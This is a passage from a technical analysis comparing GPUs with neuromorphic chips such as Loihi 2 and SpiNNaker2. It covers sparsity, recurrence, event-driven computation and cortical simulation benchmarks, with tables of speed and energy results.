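Large batches remove most of this advantage. If each of 500 inputs activates its own random 1% of the neurons, 99.3% of the neurons are active for at least one input, so the GPU has to fetch nearly all the weights. A dense program fetches each weight once and uses it 500 times, which lets a card capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second reach 5 × 10¹⁴ MACs per second. A sparse program that fetches weights separately for every input handles at most 2 × 10¹¹ MACs per second, so it is faster only if each input uses less than 0.025 to 0.04% of the matrix. The brain-like network uses 0.1%, so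 with these batches it would run faster as a dense matrix, even though 99.9% of the multiplications would be wasted.

A better sparse program would share some of the fetches, so the true break-even point for large batches is probably higher. But such a program usually couldn't use the GPU's matrix units, which supply most of the GPU's arithmetic. An RTX 4090's ordinary cores perform about an eighth as many operations per second as its matrix units do at 8 bits.

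At batch size 1, a GPU can skip zeros too, so neuromorphic chips don't necessarily become faster than GPUs as networks get sparser. Even at eight bytes per active synapse, the GPU in this example handles about 70 times as many synapses per second as SpiNNaker2. But it draws about 200 times as much power, so on these rough figures SpiNNaker2 would handle about three times as many synapses per joule.

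### Patterns that suit a GPU

NVIDIA's data-centre and gaming chips have supported one sparse pattern in hardware since 2020. In 2:4 sparsity, at most two of every four consecutive weights are non-zero. Two bits are enough to record the position of each one, and the matrix units skip the others, which nearly doubles their speed, according to Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models*. (US export controls count only dense performance, so this doubling doesn't affect a chip's rating.)

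The 2:4 pattern can't exploit more than 50% zeros, and forcing a network into it reduces accuracy. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Lu and colleagues report that a Llama model with 7 billion weights has a perplexity of 5.5 when dense, 7 to 8 after irregular pruning of half the weights, and over 11 after 2:4 pruning.

Block sparsity can remove a much larger share of the weights. *Beyond Masked Sparsity* (Badour, van Keulen and Mocanu, 2026) describes a system called BLaST that removes up to 95% of the weights in some layers, in blocks that match the matrix units, with a reported 2.2-fold speed-up for a Llama model on 16 GPUs. The gain depends on good software. *Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models* (2026) tested layers with 5% of their weights left. In PyTorch, the most widely used AI programming library, block-sparse layers ran slower than dense ones at all three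 block sizes, but a custom program achieved speed-ups.

Mixture-of-experts models, which Tasou and colleagues count as sparse in a wider sense, skip whole subnetworks at a time. A small router network sends each piece of text to a few of these subnetworks, called experts, and the rest stay idle. A model that uses 2 of 64 experts skips 97% of the expert weights for each piece of text, yet every matrix multiplication it performs is dense. With a large batch, the GPU can group the pieces of text that go to the same expert, though all the experts still have to be in memory. A brain-like algorithm could use GPUs in the same way only if its neurons fell silent in large groups rather than one by one.

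### Irregular sparsity on GPUs since 2020

GPUs have become much better at handling irregular sparsity, mainly through software. *Efficient Sparse-Dense Matrix-Matrix Multiplication on GPUs Using the Customized Sparse Storage Format* (2020) found that NVIDIA's sparse library was faster than dense multiplication only when more than 99% of the values were zeros. At 90% zeros, the sparse library took 780 milliseconds and the dense library took 121. *Sparse GPU Kernels for Deep Learning* (Gale, Zaharia and colleagues, 2020) presented routines called Sputnik that made whole sparse networks 1.2 to 2.1 times as fast. According to Badour and colleagues, Sputnik becomes faster than dense multiplication at about 71% zeros.

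Software also makes a large difference to speed. Badour and colleagues multiplied a matrix with 95% zeros by a single input on one gaming card. PyTorch's sparse routine took nine times as long as dense multiplication, while their own routine took less than a third as long as dense multiplication. A poor result for a sparse network on a GPU may therefore reflect the software more than the chip.

The recent results cover different networks, GPUs and levels of precision, so the figures below are only roughly comparable.

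| | Share of zeros | Inputs at once | Speed compared with dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macko and Boža | 50% of weights | 1 | 1.2 to 1.5 times |
| Yin and Panda | 70% of weights and 70% of activity | 1 | 2.2 times on average |
| Badour and colleagues, one layer in training | 90% of weights | 1 | 3.8 times |
| Badour and colleagues, one layer in training | 90% of weights | 4 | about the same |
| Cetin and colleagues, whole model | over 99% of activity | large batches | 1.2 times |

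Sparsity helps most at batch size 1, but even there GPUs achieve only part of the possible speedup. With 70% of the weights and 70% of the activity at zero, only 9% of the weights matter, so a chip that skipped the rest without overhead would be 11 times as fast. Yin and Panda got a speedup of 2.2 times. They propose a small circuit that would decode the indices and prevent the write collisions, and estimate that it would raise the average speedup to 4.1 times and take up less than 0.1% of a GPU's area. Nobody has built it, but if the estimate is right, GPU makers could close much of the gap without adopting a neuromorphic design.

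The fall from batch size 1 to 4 in the table occurs partly because Badour and colleagues tuned the program for single inputs. With Sputnik, a program better suited to larger batches, multiplication at 95% zeros and batch size 4 was 4.6 times as fast as dense multiplication on an A100. For batches of 16 and 32, Lu and colleagues report the first program to beat dense multiplication at 50% zeros on GPUs with high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory in data-centre chips. The program is slower than dense multiplication when the batch is large.

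In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), from NVIDIA and the Japanese company Sakana AI, studied the hardest case, irregular activity in large batches. They trained language models with a penalty on neuron activity. In the feed-forward layers, which do most of a large model's arithmetic, more than 99% of the neurons were inactive for a typical word, with almost no loss of accuracy. Yet their largest model, with 2 billion weights, ran only 20.5% faster and trained only 21.9% faster than its dense equivalent.

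That gain is modest partly because of the model's design. Each feed-forward layer has three matrices, and the GPU has to multiply the first one in full to find out which neurons are active. If these layers accounted for 80% of the computation, skipping the other two matrices with no overhead would make the model 2.1 times as fast. Cetin and colleagues made it 1.2 times as fast. They present this as a substantial gain because standard sparse routines often run slower than dense ones on GPUs. They attribute that slowness to a mismatch between irregular sparsity and hardware built for dense computation.

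Speeding up one layer doesn't always speed up the whole network. When Badour and colleagues put sparse layers into GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, it used less memory but generated text about a third more slowly than the dense version, even when those layers were 99% zeros. Its predictions also got worse, with perplexity rising from 30 to over 130. Removing connections to reach brain-like sparsity can ruin a network designed to be dense, but this is little evidence about how an algorithm designed to be sparse from the start would perform.

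### The locally competitive algorithm on Loihi 2 and a GPU

A June 2026 comparison used the locally competitive algorithm, which is sparse by design. The algorithm reconstructs an image as a sum of a few small features, such as edges, from a learned dictionary, with each feature multiplied by a coefficient. It searches for the coefficients that minimise the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the coefficients' sizes. A higher λ leaves fewer coefficients above zero.

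Each coefficient belongs to a neuron with an internal state u, which changes at every step:

u ← (1 − τ) × u + τ × (input − inhibition from active neurons)

The input measures how well the neuron's feature matches its patch of the image, and τ sets how fast the neuron's state changes. A neuron sends a signal only while its state is beyond the threshold λ, and the signal suppresses neurons with overlapping features. After many steps, only a few neurons remain active. The algorithm is both recurrent and sparse, and it suits Loihi 2 unusually well.

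*Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* compares one Loihi 2 chip with an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU. Both ran 1,000 steps per image on a standard set of greyscale photographs, using the same pre-learned dictionaries of 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 pixel features. The tests covered five values of λ, several image sizes, and features placed at every pixel (stride 1) or every second pixel (stride 2). The results are five-run averages of the total time per image and the dynamic energy, which is the power drawn above idle multiplied by the time.

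| Features, image size, stride | λ | Time, Loihi 2 | Time, GPU | Dynamic energy, Loihi 2 | Dynamic energy, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5, 100 × 100, stride 1 | 0.15 | 5,550 ms | 101 ms | 3.46 J | 15.1 J |
| | 1.5 | 3,862 ms | 102 ms | 2.00 J | 15.5 J |
| 3 × 3, 100 × 100, stride 1 | 0.15 | 1,377 ms | 105 ms | 1.07 J | 10.5 J |
| | 1.5 | 848 ms | 104 ms | 0.50 J | 10.7 J |
| 5 × 5, 400 × 400, stride 2 | 0.15 | 516 ms | 85 ms | 0.30 J | 16.6 J |
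| | 1.5 | 461 ms | 86 ms | 0.23 J | 14.8 J |
| 3 × 3, full image, stride 2 | 0.15 | 205 ms | 100 ms | 0.50 J | 23.1 J |
| | 1.5 | 191 ms | 103 ms | 0.30 J | 26.5 J |

In every case, the GPU was faster, by a factor of 2 to 55, and Loihi 2 used less dynamic energy, by a factor of 4 to 89. The extra zeros from raising λ tenfold cut Loihi 2's time by 7 to 38% and its energy by 26 to 53%, but changed the GPU program's time by no more than 3%.

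The GPU took about 0.1 milliseconds per step regardless of image size, which suggests that fixed overhead, such as starting each step, took up most of the time and that much of the chip was idle. If so, processing several images together or combining many steps into one launch would probably have reduced the energy used per image. The energy figures therefore reflect the energy use of a straightforward PyTorch program, and a well-tuned one might use considerably less.

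Loihi 2's reconstructions were also often worse than the other machine's, especially at low λ, probably because the chip stores numbers with less precision. The researchers left out larger features because those didn't work reliably on the chip.

### Is dynamic energy a fair measure?

Dynamic energy leaves out static power, which a chip draws whenever it is switched on. A slow chip uses more static energy because it has to stay on for longer. Oh and Lee report that static power made up 58 to 88% of the total in measured Loihi 2 workloads, so total energy was 2.4 to 8.3 times the dynamic energy.

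If the same share applied here, Loihi 2 would need 8 to 29 joules in its slowest test, where the GPU used 15 joules plus a tenth of a second of idle power, so either machine could have used less energy. In the full-image test at the same λ, Loihi 2 would need at most about 4 joules against the GPU's 23, so its advantage there looks solid. The comparison doesn't give either machine's idle power, so the published figures aren't enough to settle the matter.

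Dynamic energy is a reasonable measure if the machine would be on anyway and has other work to do. For a sensor that waits for something to happen, idle power matters most. If one image arrives every ten seconds, each watt of idle power adds 10 joules per image, so a GPU that idled at 20 watts would use 200 joules per image before doing any work. Counting idle power could therefore either increase or reduce Loihi 2's lead.

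Either kind of energy measurement is still better evidence than most papers on spiking networks offer. Oh and Lee surveyed 17 recent papers on spiking transformers and language models. Thirteen estimated energy by counting arithmetic operations, which leaves out the energy used to read the weights, and none reported a measurement on a neuromorphic chip. Measurements also depend on what researchers count. Two published reports of the same Loihi measurement differ by a factor of seven because only one includes the activity of the conventional processors built into the chip.

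## Recurrence: fetching every weight at every step

The locally competitive algorithm took 1,000 steps per image. Each step depended on the result of the previous one, so the GPU couldn't use its idle capacity to compute several steps at once. A brain-like network would also have to run its steps in order, with far more weights to fetch at each step.

In the simplest nonlinear recurrent network, the state h changes as follows:

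h[t] = tanh(W × h[t−1] + x[t])

Here x[t] is the input at step t, W is the matrix of recurrent weights, and tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1. To compute h[1000], the program needs h[999], which needs h[998], and so on back to the start. A transformer in training doesn't have this chain, because each layer computes its results from those of the layer below and the whole text is available from the start. The GPU can therefore process a thousand positions in the text together as one matrix.

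The card in the earlier example takes 10 milliseconds to fetch a network's 10 billion 8-bit weights, so 1,000 steps take 10 seconds. If the card could process all the steps together, it would fetch the weights once and finish in about 20 milliseconds, about 500 times faster.

That comparison applies to training on recorded data. An agent acting in real time can't process inputs that haven't arrived yet, whatever its design. A transformer writing for a single user also fetches its weights again for every token (a word or part of one). In real time, the limit for either kind of network is:

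steps per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights used per step

With 10 GB of weights, the card can run 100 steps per second, just enough for neurons that fire up to 100 times per second. Cannell's estimate of 100 cards for a whole brain comes from the same kind of calculation.

### Copies that share weights

An operator could run 500 copies of the agent in step as one batch. Each copy has its own state, but that adds little traffic because a densely connected layer of 10,000 neurons has 100 million weights and only 10,000 state values per copy. The card then does 500 times as much useful work per second. Each copy runs no faster, though, and the operator needs enough work for all 500.

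The copies can no longer share one weight matrix if each keeps learning from its own experience. The GPU would then have to store and fetch 500 different matrices, which would fill 5 TB. One step for all the copies would take 5 seconds, so batching would no longer help.

Engineers could pool the changes and give every copy the same update, as they do when training one model on many GPUs, but then no copy would learn anything of its own. They could instead freeze most of the weights and let each copy change a small private share. If that share were 1%, the GPU would fetch 10 GB of common weights and 50 GB of private ones at each step. With enough memory, the GPU would do 83 times as much work as with one copy, but each copy would run at a sixth of its former speed. Whether 1% is enough depends on the learning rule.

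### Weights that stay on the chip

A GPU has some fast memory beside its processors. If the recurrent weights fit there, a program can load them once and use them at every step. *FlashRNN* (Pöppel, Beck and Hochreiter, 2024) did this on NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU with 132 processors. Each processor has 256 KB of on-chip SRAM and another 256 KB of registers, the small stores that feed the arithmetic units directly. The SRAM supplies about 33 TB per second, 11 times as much as the external memory.

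The idea is several years older. *Demystifying Parallel and Distributed Deep Learning* (2018) reports that keeping weights in registers speeds up small batches by up to about 30 times. *Exploring Sparsity in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) calculates that an NVIDIA P100 could hold a recurrent layer of about 2,600 neurons on the chip, or 24,000 if 99% of the connections were missing. Sparse connections therefore help here too. They stay the same from step to step, so the program has to work out only once how to divide them among its threads.

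This approach limits how many weights each chip can hold. The H100's SRAM and registers total about 68 MB, four times the synaptic memory of a Loihi 2. Byrnes's 10 GB would fill about 150 H100s, compared with 600 Loihi 2 chips. A GPU used this way stores its weights beside its processors, as a neuromorphic chip does, and has the same shortage of memory.

The processors also have to exchange results, because each one computes part of the new state but needs the whole state for the next step. Mishra, Tan and colleagues explain in *M²RNN* (2026) that a standard program sends these results through external memory and makes the processors wait for one another at every step. Pöppel and colleagues reduced the traffic by dividing the state into 12 blocks with no recurrent connections between them.

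They then trained small language models on eight H100s. The recurrent model took 9.9 hours with an undivided state and 5.9 hours with the state divided into 12 blocks, while a transformer of similar size took 2.9 hours. NVIDIA's own routine trained the undivided model in 4.5 hours, but that model predicted text less well, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. The two- to threefold slowdown is much smaller than the factor of 500 in the example above because the GPUs processed many texts at once and only the recurrent layers had to run step by step. The transformer also predicted text better, with a perplexity of 17.9 against about 22 for the recurrent models.

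### Linear recurrence and the parallel scan

Suppose the state changes by a linear rule instead, where a[t] and b[t] depend only on the input:

h[t] = a[t] × h[t−1] + b[t]

Two steps then combine into one of the same form:

h[2] = (a[2] × a[1]) × h[0] + (a[2] × b[1] + b[2])

One processor can work out both brackets without knowing h[0] while another combines steps 3 and 4. The next round combines the pairs into fours, and after ten rounds the GPU has covered 1,024 steps. This method, called a parallel scan, works because two linear functions in sequence make another linear function, as *A Unifying Framework for Parallelizing Sequential Models with Linear Dynamical Systems* (2025) points out. Two tanh steps, however, don't reduce to a single one.

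The drawback is that many linear networks can't keep track of a changing situation. A simple test is parity, where the network must track whether the input so far contains an odd or even number of ones. *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) tested single-layer networks on this task. Mamba2, a leading linear design, got 51% right, about as good as guessing, while two nonlinear designs got 100%.

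Parity alone overstates the problem. A linear network can compute parity if a[t] may be negative, because multiplying the state by −1 at each 1 in the input flips its sign. Tracking a series of swaps among five objects is harder. Mishra and colleagues note that tracking chess moves or evaluating a program is at least as hard as tracking these swaps, and that linear networks can't track the swaps if each state value depends only on its own past. Linear networks that mix their state values can in principle, but they are harder to train stably.

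Even a network that can represent a solution may not learn it. Mishra and colleagues trained several networks on sequences of 128 reorderings of three objects. A linear design that could in theory solve the task became less accurate on sequences longer than 256, while two nonlinear designs were still at least 99.5% accurate at 512.

A better algorithm probably won't remove the trade-off altogether. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) shows that nonlinear recurrent networks can solve problems that, under standard conjectures in complexity theory, cannot be parallelised as well as the computations of a transformer or a linear recurrent network. A transformer can get past its limits by writing out intermediate steps, but it must produce them one after another.

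However, designers may not need much nonlinear recurrence. In a model that mixed linear recurrence with a transformer's attention layers, Mishra and colleagues replaced a single layer with a nonlinear one that ran step by step. This improved accuracy about as much as replacing all the recurrent layers did, and training speed stayed within 6% of the original.

### Guessing all the states and correcting them

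Danieli and colleagues, at Apple, found a way to train nonlinear recurrent networks in parallel. They start with a guess for the state at every time step, measure how far each guess is from what the previous one implies, and approximate the nonlinear rule by a linear one near the guesses. A parallel scan then corrects all the guesses at once. This is Newton's method for solving equations, and three rounds were enough for their networks. The parallel program ran up to 665 times as fast as a simple step-by-step one. Their models with 7 billion weights had a perplexity of about 9.2, compared with 8.6 for Mamba2 and 9.6 for a transformer.

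To make this practical, they removed the recurrent connections between neurons, so each neuron's state feeds back only to itself. With full connections among 4,096 neurons, the program would have to store nearly 17 million derivatives for every time step instead of 4,096. Later layers mix the neurons' outputs, but the network no longer has loops between neurons, which account for much of the cortex's recurrence.

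Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025) proved in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models* that the method works well when small disturbances to the network's state die away. In a chaotic network, where disturbances grow, it needs too many rounds to be useful. Spiking neurons might also cause trouble, since Newton's method relies on slopes and a spike is a sudden jump. Even where the method applies, it isn't always practical yet. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) describes a nonlinear network that could in theory run this way, but all its experiments ran the network step by step.

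Neither method speeds up an agent that receives its inputs one at a time, as they happen, but both could help it learn from recordings of its past.

### Spoken digits on Loihi 2 and a small GPU

In a study published in October 2025, Meszaros and colleagues compared the resources that step-by-step computation uses on Loihi 2 and on NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano, a 15-watt GPU module for robots and other devices. Their spiking networks recognised digits spoken in English and German. Some of the networks had synaptic delays, which make a spike arrive up to 62 time steps late and so give the network some memory without loops.

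Delays largely made up for the lack of recurrence. A network with delays but no loops came within three percentage points of a recurrent one on Loihi 2. The network without loops got 67.9% of the digits right when it had no delays, against 89.5% for the recurrent network. On a harder test with 35 spoken words, the network with delays and no loops did best of all, at 69.8%, against 67.8% for a recurrent network with delays.

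The results below are for the recurrent networks on the digits. The GPU accuracies are averages of five training runs, and each Loihi 2 accuracy comes from one run, so the small differences between the machines mean little.

| Network | Hardware and batch size | Accuracy | Time per batch | Energy per digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With delays | Loihi 2, 1 | 90.9% | 1.54 ms | 0.36 mJ |
| | Jetson, 1 | 88.8% | 27.9 ms | 93.3 mJ |
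| | Jetson, 4 (lowest energy) | 88.8% | 43.6 ms | 41.9 mJ |
| Without delays | Loihi 2, 1 | 89.5% | 1.49 ms | 0.33 mJ |
| | Jetson, 1 | 87.0% | 26.0 ms | 85.0 mJ |
| | Jetson, 128 (lowest energy) | 87.0% | 156.4 ms | 6.5 mJ |

At batch size 1, with delays, Loihi 2 was 18 times as fast as the Jetson and used about 260 times less energy. At the Jetson's best batch sizes, Loihi 2 used about 116 times less energy with delays and 20 times less without. When the Jetson processed 128 digits at once, it averaged 1.2 milliseconds per digit, slightly less than Loihi 2, but each answer took 156 milliseconds to arrive.

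The Jetson's delay at batch size 1 probably came mostly from launching kernels (small GPU programs), not from memory bandwidth. The network had only 512 hidden neurons and left much of the GPU idle. The program launched three kernels at every time step, and each launch took about 10 microseconds. Meszaros and colleagues say this overhead largely set the speed, but they don't give an exact share. At 30 microseconds per step, about 870 steps would account for the full 26-millisecond delay. The best networks used one-millisecond steps, so a word lasting a little under a second would take about that many. A program that stayed on the GPU from one step to the next, like that of Pöppel and colleagues, could avoid much of the launch overhead.

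Two other conditions favoured Loihi 2. It used 8-bit weights, while the Jetson used 32-bit weights. The researchers expect that 8-bit weights would improve the Jetson's large-batch results about fourfold, which would cut the 20-fold gap to about fivefold. They also loaded a single sample into Loihi 2's memory and processed it repeatedly, so the measurements exclude loading new data.

The Jetson is also a poor guide to how a data-centre GPU would do. Delays limited it to batches of four because the spikes in transit had to fit in its 2 MB cache, and a larger chip would have more room. When running one tiny network, though, a data-centre GPU would power even more idle circuits and would still have to launch the kernels. It would probably look worse than the Jetson at batch size 1 and much better with large batches.

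### Dragon Hatchling, a brain model reshaped for GPUs

Designers can also change the algorithm to suit the chip. *The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025), from the company Pathway, starts with a language model built as a network of neurons that send signals along individual connections. Training sets some connections permanently. Others act as working memory and strengthen while the model reads, whenever activity in one neuron follows activity in another.

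The GPU version drops the individual wiring between neurons. Each neuron's signal instead goes into a shared message of 256 numbers, which every neuron receives. The paper compares this change to replacing wires with radio. In a model with 32,768 neurons, one full matrix of connections would need more than a billion weights. The GPU version instead uses two thin, dense matrices of 8.4 million weights each, which a GPU can multiply efficiently.

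They also arranged the working memory so that a GPU could train the model on many tokens at once. Each layer updates its memory by addition, and what it adds depends on the layer below, not on the memory's earlier contents. The updates from one time step to the next are therefore linear within each layer, and the nonlinear steps lie between layers, as in a transformer.

The GPU version matched transformers modelled on GPT-2 on language and translation tasks, at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion weights. Those models are small by current standards, and GPT-2 dates from 2019, but the result shows that a design based on the brain can still work after heavy changes. Kosowski and colleagues say that being able to train on GPUs made their work 100 to 100,000 times as cost- and time-effective as using designs they could train only on CPUs. They acknowledge that some of those designs might learn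 better. Because GPUs influenced which brain-like algorithm they tested, its success on GPUs is weak evidence about the ones they left out.

Its working memory would also make copies harder to batch. A ten-layer model with 25 million weights has about 84 million numbers in working memory, and each copy needs its own set. Only about 5% of the neurons are active for a typical token, so a program could skip most of that memory, but it would have to exploit irregular sparsity, which GPUs handle poorly.

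### A language model reshaped for Loihi 2

*Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* describes a language model adapted to neuromorphic chips. It has 370 million weights, and in its large matrices each weight is −1, 0 or 1 times a common scale, so additions and subtractions replace most multiplications. Its recurrence is linear, and each state value depends only on its own past and the current input. The weights and state values stay on 24 chips, each of which holds one of the model's 24 blocks.

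The table compares it with GPUs at batch size 1, on texts of 500 to 16,000 tokens. Reading means processing existing text, and writing means producing new tokens one at a time.

| | Writing, tokens per second | Writing, energy per token | Reading, tokens per second | Reading, energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Loihi 2 chips | 41.5 | 0.4 J | 6,632 | 3.7 mJ |
| H100, same model | 13 to 14 | 10 J | 11,400 to 84,600 | 0.9 to 6.1 mJ |
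| H100, transformer of the same size | 21 to 23 | 5.5 to 8.2 J | 21,600 to 60,500 | 3.8 to 11.3 mJ |
| Jetson, transformer with 400 million weights | 13 to 15 | 0.7 to 1.2 J | 850 to 3,150 | 6.8 to 11.7 mJ |

Loihi 2 was fastest at writing and used the least energy. The H100 was faster at reading with the same model, and it also used less energy on texts of 4,000 tokens or more.

The H100 generated text suspiciously slowly, at 13 or 14 tokens per second. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up 0.74 GB, which the H100 can read about 4,000 times per second, so its bandwidth would allow it to run about 300 times as fast. Software overhead must have taken up nearly all the time. A program that reached half the bandwidth limit would use less energy per token than Loihi 2, even if the H100 drew its full 700 watts. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Loihi 2 beats a well-programmed data-centre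 GPU at generating text.

The model also scored lower than a transformer of the same size, averaging 39.6% on six language tests compared with 41.1%. Qwen2, a transformer with 500 million weights and better training, averaged 51.1%. The Loihi 2 figures leave out the first and last layers, which convert between words and numbers and would need about seven more chips.

On Loihi 2, generating tokens was 160 times slower than processing input tokens. The chips process input like an assembly line, with a different token in each block. During generation, the next token can't enter the first block until the last block has finished the current one, so only one chip does useful work at a time while the other 23 sit idle and still draw power. From tests on a single chip, the researchers had estimated that the whole model would use 59 millijoules per generated token, but they measured 405 millijoules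 when they ran all 24 blocks.

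## Event-driven computation: working only when a signal arrives

Event-driven computation aims to use little power while waiting for a signal, so the idle chips in that test would ideally have drawn almost none. In *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons*, Brette, Rudolph and colleagues compare two ways to simulate a spiking network. A clock-driven program updates all the neurons at every time step, while an event-driven program updates a neuron only when it receives or sends a spike.

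### Counting the operations

An example network has N = 1 million neurons, each with p = 1,000 synapses and an average firing rate F of one spike per second. The program advances in steps of dt = 1 millisecond.

| Work | Formula | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Update every neuron at every step | N ÷ dt | 10⁹ |
| Process only the synapses that a spike reaches | N × p × F | 10⁹ |
| Process every synapse at every step | N × p ÷ dt | 10¹² |

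Skipping the synapses of silent neurons reduces the synaptic work a thousandfold. The saving shrinks as neurons fire more often, and it disappears at 1,000 spikes per second, when every neuron fires at every step. If looking up a spike's targets makes each operation take ten times as much work as going through all the synapses in order, the break-even rate falls to 100 spikes per second. That is still about the highest rate Cannell assumes for neurons in the brain, and far above their average. As with other sparse activity, batching removes much of the saving. A GPU running 500 copies of the network together has to fetch about 39% of the weights at each step instead of 0.1%.

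Skipping neuron updates saves much less. Each neuron in the example receives 1,000 spikes per second, an average of one per step. A program that updated neurons only when spikes arrived would therefore perform about 10⁹ updates per second, as many as the clock-driven program, and more at higher firing rates. Brette and colleagues get the same result with figures closer to the cortex, using 10,000 synapses per neuron, one spike per second and steps of 0.1 milliseconds.

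An event-driven update also takes more computation. In most models, the program has to calculate when each affected neuron will next fire and keep these predicted times in order. The calculation requires a formula for the neuron's state at any future moment, which exists only for fairly simple neurons. In a conventional event-driven program, the computation per spike grows in proportion to the number of neurons, because the program has to find the one that fires next. *SparseProp* (2023) presents a method that reduces this growth to the logarithm of the number of neurons in sparse networks.

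Many simulators combine the two approaches by updating neurons at fixed time steps and synapses only when a spike arrives. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) counts a spiking network's operations on this basis, with about two arithmetic operations for each synapse a spike reaches. Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2 normally combine the approaches too, and GPUs can as well, so the method is not unique to neuromorphic chips. Any advantage those chips have comes from delivering spikes faster or with less energy.

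Operation counts are a poor guide to energy use. Oh and Lee estimate that three published spiking transformers would use at least 10 to 26 times as much energy on Loihi 2 as their operation counts imply, mostly because the chip has to read a weight for every synaptic operation. Idle power also limits the savings from working only when a signal arrives. Scholze and colleagues found that SpiNNaker2 drew 425 milliwatts with all its processors busy at low voltage, 235 milliwatts with all of them asleep, and 75 milliwatts with them switched off.

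The chip also ran a network that recognises hand gestures from a camera that sends a signal only when a pixel changes. It used 1.02 joules when it ran at full speed throughout. This fell to 0.74 joules, or 28% less, when each processor raised its voltage and clock speed only for steps with many incoming spikes. Running slowly all the time used the most energy, 2.01 joules, because each step took three times as long.

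### A square millimetre of cortex

The standard speed test for brain simulators is Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann's model of the circuit beneath one square millimetre of cortex. It has about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, and its neurons fire about three times per second on average. The simulation has to advance in steps of 0.1 milliseconds to be accurate, so one second of activity takes about 0.8 billion neuron updates. It also takes about 1 billion synaptic operations if the simulator processes a synapse only when its input neuron fires, compared with 3 trillion if it processes every synapse at every step.

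*Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (2021) notes that larger brain networks are necessarily less densely connected, so the network it models is unusually hard to simulate for its size. Each neuron connects to nearly 4,000 others, and *NeuroRing* (2026) identifies delivering spikes to all of them as a major design problem.

*Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reviews the results up to 2023. A valid simulation has to reproduce the model's firing rates, the irregularity of its spikes and the correlations between neurons. The review then compares speed and energy per synaptic operation. The energy figure is the total energy divided by the number of synaptic operations, so it includes neuron updates, communication and idle power.

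In 2018, NVIDIA's V100 GPU ran a cortical model at about half of real-time speed, while the neuromorphic system SpiNNaker, the predecessor of SpiNNaker2, ran it at a twentieth of real-time speed and used nine times as much energy. SpiNNaker's designers had built it for one-millisecond simulation steps, and its software divided the model poorly among its processors. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) reports that better software brought the same chips up to real-time speed.

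Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues hold the current record, which dates from October 2026. They ran the model on four IPUs, machine-learning chips from Graphcore, and describe the work in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026). Some other machines in the table use FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

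| Machine | Year | Speed relative to real time | Energy per synaptic operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker | 2018 | 0.05 times | 4,400 nJ |
| V100 GPU | 2018 | 0.5 times | 470 nJ |
| SpiNNaker, new software | 2019 | 1 times | 601 nJ |
| Two CPU servers | 2022 | 1.9 times | 480 nJ |
| RTX 4090 GPU | 2023 | 3.7 times | 74 nJ |
| neuroAIx, 35 FPGA boards | 2023 | 20 times | 48 nJ |
| One FPGA | 2024 | 1.3 times | 21 nJ, or 9 nJ for the FPGA fabric alone |
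| Four IPUs | 2026 | 22.7 times | 13 nJ |

The RTX 4090's energy figure covers the whole computer, measured at the wall socket, but the IPUs' figure covers only the four chips, which drew about 290 watts. The rest of the machine would have to draw another 1,300 watts to bring the IPUs up to the GPU's 74 nanojoules (nJ), so they probably use less energy. Smaller gaps in the table are less reliable. For one IBM cluster of FPGAs, *NeuroRing* gives 783 nJ per operation, while Senk and colleagues, who reassessed the cluster's energy use, give 284 nJ.

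An IPU has no special circuits for spikes, and the program updates every neuron at every step. But like a neuromorphic chip, it keeps the synapses beside the processors, with 624 KB of memory in each of its 1,472 cores. The neuroAIx machine is only about a tenth slower even though it reads its synapses from external memory. It has dedicated circuits for routing spikes and shortcuts between distant boards, so fast communication seems to matter at least as much as where the synapses are stored. When Schöfmann and colleagues used eight IPUs instead of four, the speed fell from 22.7 to at most 15.6 times real time, because communicating across more chips slowed the simulation more than the extra computing power sped it up.

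The GPU used only a small part of its memory bandwidth, so bandwidth doesn't explain its result. Running the model in real time requires about 7 GB per second if each synapse takes seven bytes, as in the IPU program. An RTX 4090 can read 150 times that. The card handled about 3.5 billion synaptic operations per second, less than 1% of the 10¹² weights per second that its bandwidth allows. The network is too small to occupy the whole card, and kernel-launch delays alone would limit the program to about ten times real time. A larger network, or a program that avoided the launches, might use much more of the card's capacity.

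### Where are the newer neuromorphic chips?

Schöfmann and colleagues list no result for SpiNNaker2 or Loihi 2. The best neuromorphic result for the full model is still SpiNNaker's from 2019. The RTX 4090 is 3.7 times as fast and uses an eighth of the energy, but it is made on a 5-nanometre process, compared with 130 nanometres for SpiNNaker.

Senk and colleagues project that SpiNNaker's design would beat all the CPUs and GPUs in their review if its transistors were as small. Their team includes both designers of SpiNNaker and developers of the rival CPU and GPU programs. They assume that fitting more transistors into the same area does not increase a chip's power draw, but acknowledge that this has become less and less true below 65 nanometres.

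They expect SpiNNaker2 to be about ten times as energy-efficient as SpiNNaker, which would put it at about 60 nJ per synaptic operation, roughly the same as the RTX 4090. Judging by its peak figures, the chip could do much better. It can handle 1.8 billion synaptic operations per second and draws about 1.25 watts with all its processors running at full speed, or 0.7 nJ per operation. That figure is for one-millisecond steps and excludes the host computer and communication between chips, so only a run of the full model would show how much energy it needs.

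BrainScaleS instead uses analogue circuits that behave like neurons. It runs 10,000 times faster than biology and uses no more than 12 nJ per operation, but it can hold only a reduced version of the model, with at most 43 million synapses.

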